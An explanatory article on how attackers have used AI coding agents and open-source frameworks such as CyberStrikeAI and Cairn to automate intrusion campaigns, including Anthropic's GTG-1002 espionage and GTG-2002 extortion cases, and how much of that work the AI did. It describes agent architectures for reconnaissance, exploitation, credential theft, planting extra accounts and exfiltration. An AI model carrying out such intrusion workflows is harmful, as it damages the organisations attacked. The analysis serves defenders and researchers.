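# AI coding agents and security tools in automated intrusion campaigns

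## Coding agents, intrusions and what counts as automation

An AI coding agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files and act on the results over many steps. Software developers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and repair code. Since 2025, attackers have also used them to carry out much of the work in intrusion campaigns, by connecting them to ordinary tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses). An intrusion campaign is a connected series of break-ins, or attempts, by one actor against one or more organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such campaign against roughly 30 organisations. A few months later, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), a single operator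 broke into nine Mexican government agencies in much the same way.

People disagree about how far AI automated these campaigns, and some of the disagreement is about terminology. Journalists use "automated", "AI-assisted" and "autonomous" as near-synonyms, although a campaign can be any one of them without being the others.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a question with text. If a programmer asks one why some software tests are failing, it gives advice, and the programmer still has to open the files, make the change and run the tests again. A coding agent does that work itself. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a run of the tests, and the surrounding software runs them and returns the output, which lists three failures. The model then requests the contents of the faulty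 file and the file that holds the tests. It edits the faulty file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The model then reports that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because this message doesn't request a tool. The agent took five actions in response to one sentence from the user, without being told which files to read or what to change in them.

The model on its own can only produce text. The software around it, called an agent framework or, in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a harness, runs the tools and feeds the results back. Claude Code can run any command that its user could type into a terminal. Users can also add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The loop isn't specific to programming. If the agent had a network scanner instead of the test suite, it would still run a tool, read the output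 and choose the next step.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent by that last element, the model deciding for itself how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. Settings partly determine how long the agent works before a person steps in. In one mode, Claude Code asks before every file edit and shell command. In another, a second automated system reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without notifying the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The same model may therefore look like a closely supervised assistant in one log and an independent operator in another.

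### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists mostly describe intrusions in terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE groups the behaviour under 15 goals, which it calls tactics.

| Stage | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find out what systems a target has and where they may be weak. |
| Resource development | Obtain the servers, accounts and tools that the operation will need. |
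| Initial access | Get into the target's network. |
| Execution | Run malicious code there. |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold. |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher permissions, such as an administrator's. |
| Stealth | Make the activity look like normal behaviour. |
| Defense impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening. |
| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords. |
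| Discovery | Learn how the network looks from the inside. |
| Lateral movement | Go from one compromised system to others in the same network. |
| Collection | Gather the data that the attacker came for. |
| Command and control | Communicate with the compromised systems in order to direct them. |
| Exfiltration | Copy stolen data out of the victim's systems. |
| Impact | Disrupt, alter or destroy systems and data. |

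Real attackers skip stages, repeat them and go back. Older reports use a slightly different list, because stealth and defense impairment were a single category until the release documented in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Initial access often depends on an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker knows of it. Most attackers do not need a zero-day. In the NCSC's *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools* (2018), the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US observed that attackers commonly get in through unpatched flaws or badly configured systems.

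The five authorities also found that penetration testers, hostile states, organised criminals and amateurs use the same free tools. A tester who wants to know whether an intruder could reach the payroll database has to try to reach it, with the owner's permission but by the same steps and with the same software. Mimikatz, a program from 2007 that recovers other users' passwords from a Windows computer, is now part of several penetration-testing suites. Unknown hackers used it in 2011 against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates for websites, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month. Criminals also buy, steal or crack commercial testing software, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense records.

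Logs contain little evidence of whether someone had permission to run a command. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, give the example of a command that displays a computer's network settings. Technicians routinely run it to fix a faulty connection, and intruders run it to find out where they are in a network. Defenders who monitor networks face this difficulty, as do AI developers who must judge whether a request to scan a server comes from someone the server's owner has hired.

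### Scripts, assistance and autonomy

Attackers automated their work long before they had language models. Scripts can drive many of Mimikatz's functions, and the five authorities warned that this lets an intruder move quickly through a compromised network. The NotPetya attack of 2017 used Mimikatz to extract administrators' passwords on thousands of computers, used the ones that worked to spread through networks, and encrypted hard drives as it spread. NotPetya probably took less human attention per victim than most of the AI-run intrusions described since. But it could make only the choices its authors had written into it, and such a script fails or does something useless when a network differs from what its author expected.

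Assistance, by contrast, means that a person keeps control of the process and hands over well-defined parts of it (*Measuring Data Science Automation*, 2025). An attacker who has a model draft a phishing email, then corrects and sends it, is using assistance. Autonomy is how much of a task an agent completes without a person choosing or approving the steps. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) compares an older web scanner, which crawls a site and flags whatever matches its list of known signatures, with an agent that picks out the promising parts of the site, writes an exploit for them and interprets the results. Mayoral-Vilches, whose background is in robotics, considers a system autonomous only if it adapts in this way, so a scanner doesn't qualify even if it runs unattended.

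Mayoral-Vilches turns this into a scale from 0 to 5, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. At level 1, a person makes every decision and the tools only execute. At level 2, a model suggests actions and a person carries them out. A level 3 system can run a complete attack sequence in a well-defined setting but needs a person for unusual cases, and a level 4 system handles nearly the whole job under oversight. In June 2025, Mayoral-Vilches put the best systems at levels 3 to 4 and found none at level 5. One of them was XBOW, an AI penetration tester that had topped the leaderboard of a bug-bounty site. Its maker's security team reviewed the findings before submission, although the company advertised XBOW as needing no human input.

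The scale is useful, but it fits attackers less well than the testers for whom Mayoral-Vilches made it. Level 4 is distinguished from level 3 partly by the ability to repair the weaknesses the system finds, which attackers do not need. Mayoral-Vilches also excludes a system from level 5 if a person could veto any of its actions. That standard is sensible for a product marketed as fully autonomous, but it puts a criminal who clicks "approve" twice in an afternoon in the same class as one who supervises every command.

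General assessments often use a coarser division. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report distinguished AI that assists with steps of an attack from AI that carries out the whole attack, and found no reports of a fully autonomous attack. In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jiwon Lim called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". Both assessments predate the autumn 2026 reports of attacks with no person in the loop.

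### What "80 percent" is a percentage of

A claim that AI did most of an attack needs a unit, such as actions or decisions. In the earlier harmless example, the agent performed every action. It ran the tests twice, read two files and edited one. But the person chose the goal, so the agent made almost none of the decisions about what to do.

The Mexican case is a real example of the same gap. Check Point Research counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI executed over 34 sessions, or almost five commands per prompt. If prompts and commands are treated as equal units of activity, the AI accounts for 83 percent of the total. Lim nonetheless describes the operator as having personally directed every stage of the intrusion, and both descriptions can be right.

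Automation can also be measured by time. In one exploitation sequence that Anthropic describes from the 2025 espionage campaign, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, which puts the agent's share of the time between 86 and 99 percent. The operator's few minutes included the decision to go ahead with the exploitation. Time is also an unreliable measure because a faster model finishes sooner and would appear to have done less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that half of all turns in Claude Code, from the agent's start to its next stop, lasted under about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1 percent lasted more than 45 minutes. Neither number is comparable with the "five-hour tasks" of capability tests, which are measured by how long they would take a person.

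The most careful count of decisions comes from ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as finished) and about 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). The agent's share was therefore about 30 percent or 80 percent, depending on which kind of decision is counted. These sessions were not attacks, and a model's reading of a transcript is imprecise, but the published accounts of the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach contain no comparable count.

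Counting approvals is also misleading. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had stopped approving each step and were watching for trouble instead, so judging by approvals alone would overstate the drop in oversight.

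### Uplift

Uplift is what an attacker achieves with AI beyond what the same attacker would achieve without it, and none of these shares measures it. Researchers can measure it directly by giving some people access to a model, withholding it from others, and comparing their results on the same task. Developers' safety policies use the term "material uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one policy that measures uplift against other publicly available research or tools, and criticises the policy for not defining how much uplift is material.

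Uplift can take several forms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines one of them, volume uplift, as a ratio:

$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{\text{attempts per attacker with AI} \times \text{attackers with AI}}{\text{attempts per attacker at baseline} \times \text{attackers at baseline}}$$

Suppose 100 groups would each make 10 attempts a year without AI, and 120 groups would each make 15 with it. The ratio of attempts with AI to attempts without it is 1,800 to 1,000, or 1.8. The ratio can also fall below one, as it does in the paper's model of espionage by the most capable attackers, where current AI reduces the number of attacks. Target uplift, the paper's term for the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims than before, has no such simple formula.

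*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses "uplift" in a second sense, which can cause confusion. It reserves the word for cases in which AI works alongside a person and uses "autonomy" for those in which AI runs the attack. In the comparative sense, an attack can involve both uplift and autonomy, or one with little or none of the other. An agent that does unattended what its owner could have done with a free script provides autonomy but hardly any uplift. A stuck attacker may get a great deal of uplift from a single good answer, with no autonomy involved.

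A successful attack that used AI does not show how much the AI helped, because nobody observed the same attacker trying without it. If the victim had left a known flaw unpatched, free tools might have been enough. Lim writes that the Mexican operator did far better than would have been possible without AI. That may well be true, but the record of prompts and commands cannot establish it. Counts of attacks don't show how much AI helped either. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported 89 percent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, but that figure would rise even if the same attackers carried out the same attacks and merely began using a chatbot.

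### Who produces the evidence

AI developers publish case reports based on the prompts and replies they can see on their own services. They cannot see activity elsewhere; Anthropic acknowledges that it saw only the use of Claude in the espionage campaign. Outsiders also have trouble checking these reports. Anthropic's November 2025 report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that let others recognise an attack. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the report because of this omission.

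Security firms sometimes recover files from servers that an attacker controlled, and the counts of prompts and commands in the Mexican case come from such files. These files are the most detailed evidence of who did what, though they presumably overrepresent attackers who are careless with their servers. Other investigators start from the victims' side. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) mentions the security firm Gambit's work on Mexico and also a finding by Amazon researchers that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices across dozens of countries. Investigators who start from the victims' side can confirm that a break-in happened, but they have to infer what the AI contributed unless they also obtain the attacker's records.

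Developers also study misuse across many cases. Anthropic, for example, compared attackers by the techniques they requested. This gives a better picture of typical misuse than any single case can, but it covers only one company's customers. Academic groups, government institutes and developers also run controlled tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assesses uplift with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and assesses autonomous attack in 32 simulated environments. A capture-the-flag score measures what a model can solve, and it measures uplift only when compared with the scores of people who worked without the model. Studies with human participants include that comparison, but they use volunteers and practice targets instead of criminals and real targets.

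## How security tools are connected to coding agents

In the earlier programming example, one agent worked for a short time with tools already on the user's computer. An intrusion campaign can last for weeks and involve dozens of targets and security programs. Attackers described in several public reports use similar setups to manage this. A model plans the work and assigns parts of it to sub-agents, which use existing security programs through tool servers. The software stores what the agents find, and a person steps in at a few chosen points.

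### The parts of the arrangement

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the scan results for one large network may exceed that limit. To get around this, a lead agent breaks a goal into tasks and hands each to a sub-agent, usually another session of a model with narrower instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that used this method against roughly fifty organisations. The lead agent divided up reconnaissance and the work that follows a break-in, and many sub-agents carried out the tasks in parallel. Without the lead agent, a person would have had to write out each task.

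Developers wrote most security programs for people, who type a command and read the output. A tool server connects such a program to an agent. It gives the model a description of the program and its required inputs, runs the program on request and returns the result as text. The usual standard for these servers is MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Connecting three agents to 100 programs separately would take 300 connectors. If they all support the same standard, 103 are enough, one for each agent and each program, and any of the agents can use a server that someone else has published.

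The espionage group used tool servers to reach a program for analysing compiled software and a search engine for internet-connected systems, and the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign also used tool servers. Another campaign consisted almost entirely of ready-made parts, according to *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a summary from UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas. The attacker combined a commercially available model, a general-purpose agent framework and a public MCP server for searching and scanning the internet. MCP mainly saves attackers the work of fitting the parts together. It isn't essential, since a coding agent can run command-line programs directly.

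Stored records let the work continue after a session ends, without the operator having to brief each new session. The espionage group's software kept target lists, stolen passwords, the state of each intrusion and standing instructions, so a new session could start in the middle of a campaign. Its reconnaissance workflow also used the findings of each round to add targets for the next. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, an investigation published by the security company Hunt.io, describes a similar system called SecFlow. Its agents could read what earlier agents had discovered, so work on a single target could branch into several specialist tasks. Such records are also a liability for the attacker, because an investigator who obtains them gets an orderly account of the campaign.

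The last part is the human operator, who in Anthropic's cases mostly still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. But the same attacker can require human approval at different stages in different systems. One Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracked ran two systems. In the first, the operator wrote a file defining the scope of the work for each target, agents searched for weaknesses, and the software retested their findings before adding them to a report. In the second, agents looked for and exploited flaws in web applications without supervision.

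A person can also review the results after a break-in. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operator who used Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, to support an automated system that scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. The operator then sorted through the access and checked the stolen data. This review did not slow the break-ins, though requiring approval before each exploit would have slowed them a great deal.

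### Why the combination matters more than new techniques

Anthropic lists the methods behind its cases as stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services, phishing and SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases through web forms. It concludes that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique, though a hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, against at least four sites. One of the espionage group's workflows also produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month. If the findings were correct, the flaws were new, but the group found them through the same cycle of searching, testing, recording and trying again. In SecFlow's case, the AI organised the work, while conventional scripts and public code carried out the break-ins.

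The change is in how much work a person has to do between the steps. Suppose an intruder wants to check 1,000 servers and needs ten minutes to read each scan result and choose what to try next. An ordinary scanner may finish overnight, but the reading and choosing take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Computer scientists call the resulting limit Amdahl's law. If agents take over a share *p* of the working time, and do that share instantly, then

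$$\text{greatest possible speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

A tool server, a planner and stored records are each more useful when the others are in place, because the remaining human work limits how fast the job can go. Automating work that takes up three quarters of the time makes the job at most four times as fast, while automating 95 percent makes it up to twenty times as fast. With only a tool server, a person still has to plan and keep notes, and a planner without stored records needs a new briefing for every session.

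Anthropic also argues that when an attempt takes little labour, attackers have reason to try targets that were once not worth the trouble. The harm to each victim doesn't rise in the same way, and several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's cases came from operations in which a person directed every step.

### Public frameworks

An attacker can build this arrangement or download much of it. PentAGI, an open-source project by the developer VXControl, provides a team of agents for penetration testing. Anthropic links the Russian-speaking criminal and the hacktivist to public frameworks of this kind. HexStrike AI, which the security researcher Muhammad Osama released in 2025, centres on an MCP server that gives models access to more than 150 security programs. In September 2025, Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing using it against newly disclosed flaws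 in Citrix devices. Forum posts are weak evidence of break-ins, since the people posting may be boasting or advertising.

A developer who uses the name oritera created Cairn. According to DEV.co's *Cairn*, a software agency's summary of the project, it dates from April 2026 and solved all 54 problems in a hackathon run by the Chinese company Tencent. Its agents coordinate through a stored, shared map of established facts and open lines of inquiry, rather than by sending each other messages. Each agent reads the map, works on one line of inquiry and writes the result back. The developer first tried the design on penetration testing, but DEV.co considers it equally applicable to mathematical proofs and puzzles. Cairn contains no scanners or exploits, so users have to add their own. Its documentation warns that unauthorised use may be illegal, but the software doesn't check whether a user has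 permission to test a target.

By the autumn of 2026, investigators had found extensive misuse of Cairn. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026), a researcher at the security company NorForge, reports finding more than 20 openly accessible Cairn control panels that were probably in malicious use. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) counts at least three separate attackers, whose aims included financial theft and lasting access to victims' systems. In November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described another campaign run with Cairn, and Amazon reported attacks on universities that *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* (Paganini, 2026) also links to Cairn.

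The developer of CyberStrikeAI, who is based in China and uses the name Ed1s0nZ, describes it as a security testing platform with more than 100 integrated tools, predefined roles for agents and a library of specialised testing skills. Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* reports that it also supports MCP. Ed1s0nZ first published code for it on 8 November 2025. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, the network-monitoring company Team Cymru observed it on 21 IP addresses, mostly in China, Singapore and Hong Kong (*Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*).

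One of those addresses belonged to a server that Amazon had already linked to the attacks on FortiGate firewalls. The Hacker News (2026) says a suspected Russian speaker used CyberStrikeAI to carry out those attacks. Team Cymru's evidence is slightly weaker than that claim. The company found CyberStrikeAI running on the server and recorded traffic between the server and FortiGate devices, but those records do not show which program sent the traffic. The other 20 addresses may include ordinary testers.

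Team Cymru also assesses that the developer has ties to the Chinese government. Ed1s0nZ submitted the tool to a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for Chinese state security, and for a time listed an award from a vulnerability database that the security ministry oversees. These facts show contact with organisations close to the state, but not that the state commissioned CyberStrikeAI. The tool is also public, and the Russian-speaking attacker appears to have used it, so its origin is weak evidence of who is using it.

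### CyberStrikeAI in Japan

TrendAI, the enterprise security business of the Japanese company Trend Micro, published the most detailed account of CyberStrikeAI in use on 23 October 2026. It analysed three server environments that attackers had used against Japanese organisations. The servers held tools, target lists, results and command histories. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the three differed greatly in how much the AI did.

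In the first, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, which covered reconnaissance, finding and exploiting weaknesses, keeping access, exfiltrating data and writing reports. The platform could also produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese. During a short period in October, it tested at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. Each organisation had a report in the same format, with an index of evidence. TrendAI took this uniformity as a sign that the platform had produced the reports through a fixed process, since an operator's own notes would have varied more. TrendAI did not know which AI models the attacker had used.

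The platform tested 19 organisations, but that number doesn't measure success because a test can find nothing or stop short of a break-in. The count of 44 agents doesn't measure success either, since it reflects how the software divides up its work. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, so a smaller number of agents can cover a wide range of targets. The uniform reports are better evidence of automation than either number because they show the same process running from target to target.

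In one of the other two environments, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-building over 24 days in August and September. That attacker broke into a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land records, commercial records, email data and Windows credentials. In the other, an experienced operator used AI only to help write tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reports Chinese-language traits in all three cases, but TrendAI found no evidence that they shared an operator.

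The most clearly described theft came from an attack that a person led. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) reports that attackers still get in through outdated public systems and faulty settings. TrendAI compared this to "looking for unlocked doors" and said AI lets attackers try thousands at once.

Investigators found ARTEX, another AI penetration-testing system, on servers used against Japanese companies that same autumn. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that eight firms had disclosed breaches. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that by mid-November, a Japanese-led investigation had counted about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October. Most of them hosted tools such as ARTEX. JPCERT/CC, which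 coordinates responses to computer security incidents in Japan, was tracking 600 to 700 of these servers. There were presumably far fewer attackers than servers, since one attacker can rent many.

### Whether public frameworks spread the arrangement

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the operating model of the 2025 espionage campaign had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", and added that public frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the same structure for anyone who downloads them. Anthropic's cases support the first claim much better than the second, although together the claims suggest that the frameworks caused the spread.

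The cases include state-linked groups, criminals and a hacktivist, all of whom used agents for large parts of an intrusion. Anthropic profiles five intrusion groups at length but names only two, the Russian-speaking criminal and the hacktivist, as users of public frameworks. It describes the Russian espionage group and the Chinese-speaking group as building their own workflows. Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters also appeared to have their own tools. Anthropic adds that several operations ran on public frameworks or software derived from them, so the number may be higher than two, but its case studies include no example of a state-linked group using them.

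"Every class" is also a broad phrase for a small selection of cases. The only hacktivist in the case studies is one French-speaking person, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable rather than typical. The groups also differed in how much they automated. A person made each targeting decision in the Russian espionage operation, while some of the criminal systems ran for hours or days with little supervision.

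Evidence from outside Anthropic also indicates that AI use is spreading among state-linked attackers. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) finds that such groups used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026. In one case, an agent used by a China-aligned group carried out reconnaissance and lateral movement inside a network without direct instructions, according to SMBtech's *Nation-State Threat Actors Embed AI Across Attack Chains, TrendAI Report Finds* (2026). This case doesn't connect the group to a public framework.

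The campaign that Unit 42 described in November comes closer to showing that state-linked groups use public frameworks. The attackers used Cairn, and their targets included semiconductor and defence organisations, which are common targets of espionage. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that they gained access or data at ten organisations. Zorz calls them Chinese-speaking, but that doesn't show whether they worked for a government. State-linked groups may plausibly use public frameworks now, but the evidence is much firmer for criminals.

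The public frameworks may also matter less than their number of users suggests, because a coding agent can help attackers write their own. SecFlow's operator had a custom framework, and the hacktivist used Claude to build a scanner and a search platform for stolen data. If the public projects disappeared, attackers with some programming skill could probably rebuild what they needed, but those who can only run what they download would lose more.

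### The case for publishing them

Defenders face the same shortage of labour as attackers. A small company that can't pay someone to read 1,000 scan results may go years without a thorough test. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) presents an open framework of specialised agents meant to make advanced security testing more widely available, and reports strong results in capture-the-flag contests. The security company Resecurity says that the AI penetration-testing platforms attackers have adopted came out of authorised testing and vulnerability research.

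There is also direct evidence of legitimate use. Besides the malicious Cairn panels, Snorre found a considerable number that apparently belonged to red teams, testers hired by organisations to imitate attackers. These testers had left their panels open to the internet, which created a new risk for their clients because a panel can contain a client's secrets and details of its weaknesses.

David Shipley of Beauceron Security, quoted by longform.social, called it "irresponsible" to release a tool as capable as CyberStrikeAI to the public, and distinguished it from older tools that ethical hackers could use responsibly. That distinction is open to question, since criminals and hostile states have used free tools such as Mimikatz for years. His argument is stronger if it is about the skill a tool requires. People using older tools usually had to understand the output, while the operators in Anthropic's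 ShinyHunters cases often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

Defenders have the advantage of testing their own systems with full access, without hiding, and before an attacker arrives. This helps only if someone fixes what the tests find, and finding the default password on the Japanese mapping server would not have required AI. Published frameworks can therefore help defenders who have time to make repairs, but they can also increase the danger to those who do not.

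Offensive tools are also hard to define. A limit on distributing frameworks could fairly easily cover CyberStrikeAI, which comes with more than 100 security tools. Covering Cairn would be harder, because it comes with no security tools and much of its code would work equally well for solving puzzles.

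## Campaigns reported by AI developers

Anthropic has published several intrusion cases that it found by monitoring the use of its own models. It labels each group of attackers with the letters GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and a number. GTG-1002 is the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported three months after an extortion case and ten months before a larger set of cases in September 2026. Anthropic says that agents took over more of the work during that time and that people stepped in less often. The cases support the first claim well, but the second is harder to judge because much of what the attackers did themselves left no trace on Anthropic's systems.

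### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to release it unless the victims paid. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods, which it used as guidance. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through the networks. It also sorted the stolen records, used victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000 in bitcoin and were occasionally higher.

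Anthropic has described the criminal's role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In August it wrote that Claude Code made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. OODA Loop quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, comparing the case with GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions could be true if the criminal gave the orders and the agent carried all of them out, though an agent that makes strategic decisions is also directing part of the operation.

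Anthropic illustrated the extortion case with simulated excerpts instead of original logs, so outsiders cannot count how often the criminal intervened. The claim that the later attack, GTG-1002, involved less human intervention therefore rests on Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic also called GTG-1002 larger. It had more targets, at about 30 organisations, but perhaps fewer victims, since it breached only a handful and the extortion case may have affected 17.

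### How GTG-1002 worked

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress about the case in December 2025. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), one of Anthropic's automated systems for spotting misuse raised an alarm in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first offensive activity the company could confirm. Over the next ten days, investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

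The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions", without naming the victims or giving an exact number.

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The code they wrote themselves mainly connected these tools to Claude Code. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack technique.

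| Stage | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose each target and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel | Reviewed the results |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected passwords and certificates and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
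| Data collection | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved the final choice of data to exfiltrate |
| Documentation | Kept a running record of the attack | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic said humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Klein described the first of these decisions in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Claude returned a list of the systems it had found, and a person reviewed the list before Claude started testing them.

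Some of the approvals came later than they appear to in the table. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent spent two to six hours inside a victim's database. It logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details, created an extra account for later access and downloaded the results. The operator then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to exfiltrate. By that point the agent already had a way back in and had probably taken the data off the database server. The operator still decided what the group would keep, but a great deal of harm no longer depended on that decision. The approval for exploitation also came late, because the agent had already tested its exploit against the target when it asked.

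Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Graham cited the network that the attackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets and their working hours, with breaks for lunch and Chinese national holidays. Working hours are weak evidence on their own, because almost any office in China keeps similar ones. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own tool than to use a closely monitored American model. Saade suggested that the group wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is speculation, and convenience would explain the choice just as well, since Claude Code was a good product and the attackers could get accounts.

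### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

The best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic based this estimate on the operation's pace, request volume and activity patterns, but did not publish a calculation. It has also applied the figure to different things. The full report gives it as a share of "tactical operations", which excludes the choice of targets, while Anthropic's shorter summary gives it as a share of the whole campaign. In written testimony, Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks, and in oral testimony he applied it to work that had previously required humans. These percentages are unlikely to all be the same.

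Anthropic's exploitation example, used earlier to compare working times, is detailed enough to try other ways of counting. The agent found a flaw, exploited it and explored the system behind it. Anthropic lists 14 actions by the agent, grouped into five tasks, and two by the operator, who reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation.

| What is counted | Agent | Operator | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
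| Working time | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
| Actions | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Agent's tasks against operator's actions | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Decisions to go ahead with the exploit | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The count of actions falls inside Anthropic's range, but it depends on how finely someone divides the work. "Scans" and "maps" could be one item, for example, or the operator's review could be ten. The last row is as accurate as the others. The operator chose to break in, while the agent made many smaller choices, such as which weakness to pursue.

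These counts leave out the work of setting up the system. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and "human intensive". Nobody outside the group knows how long it took, but including it could greatly reduce the agents' share of the work. Suppose people spent 200 hours on the framework, and agents then worked four hours on each of 30 targets while an operator spent ten minutes on each. The agents would account for 120 of 325 hours, or 37 percent. Leaving out the 200 hours raises their share to 96 percent. If the group used the same framework against 300 targets, the agents' share would be 83 percent even with the 200 hours included. A group that reuses its software can therefore become more automated by this measure without any improvement in the model.

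Anthropic also argued that the pace of the requests proved that the AI was working autonomously, since no human could have kept up. Its first summary gave the peak as thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is far too fast for someone typing, so software must have been sending the requests. But ordinary scanners, which involve almost no decision-making, also send several requests per second, so the rate alone doesn't show that the AI was working autonomously.

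Graham also estimated that one operator had managed the equivalent of a ten-person team, though he called this preliminary. Taken literally, this would put the AI's share of the work at ten elevenths, or 91 percent. Anthropic has not described any comparison with a real team, so the estimate appears to be an expert's guess at how many people the same work would have needed. It may be a good guess, but it can't be used to check the 80 to 90 percent figure.

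Anthropic's evidence supports the looser claim that agents did most of the work between human approvals, but not the common reading that the attack was 80 to 90 percent free of human control. Klein made the same point to CyberScoop, calling the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

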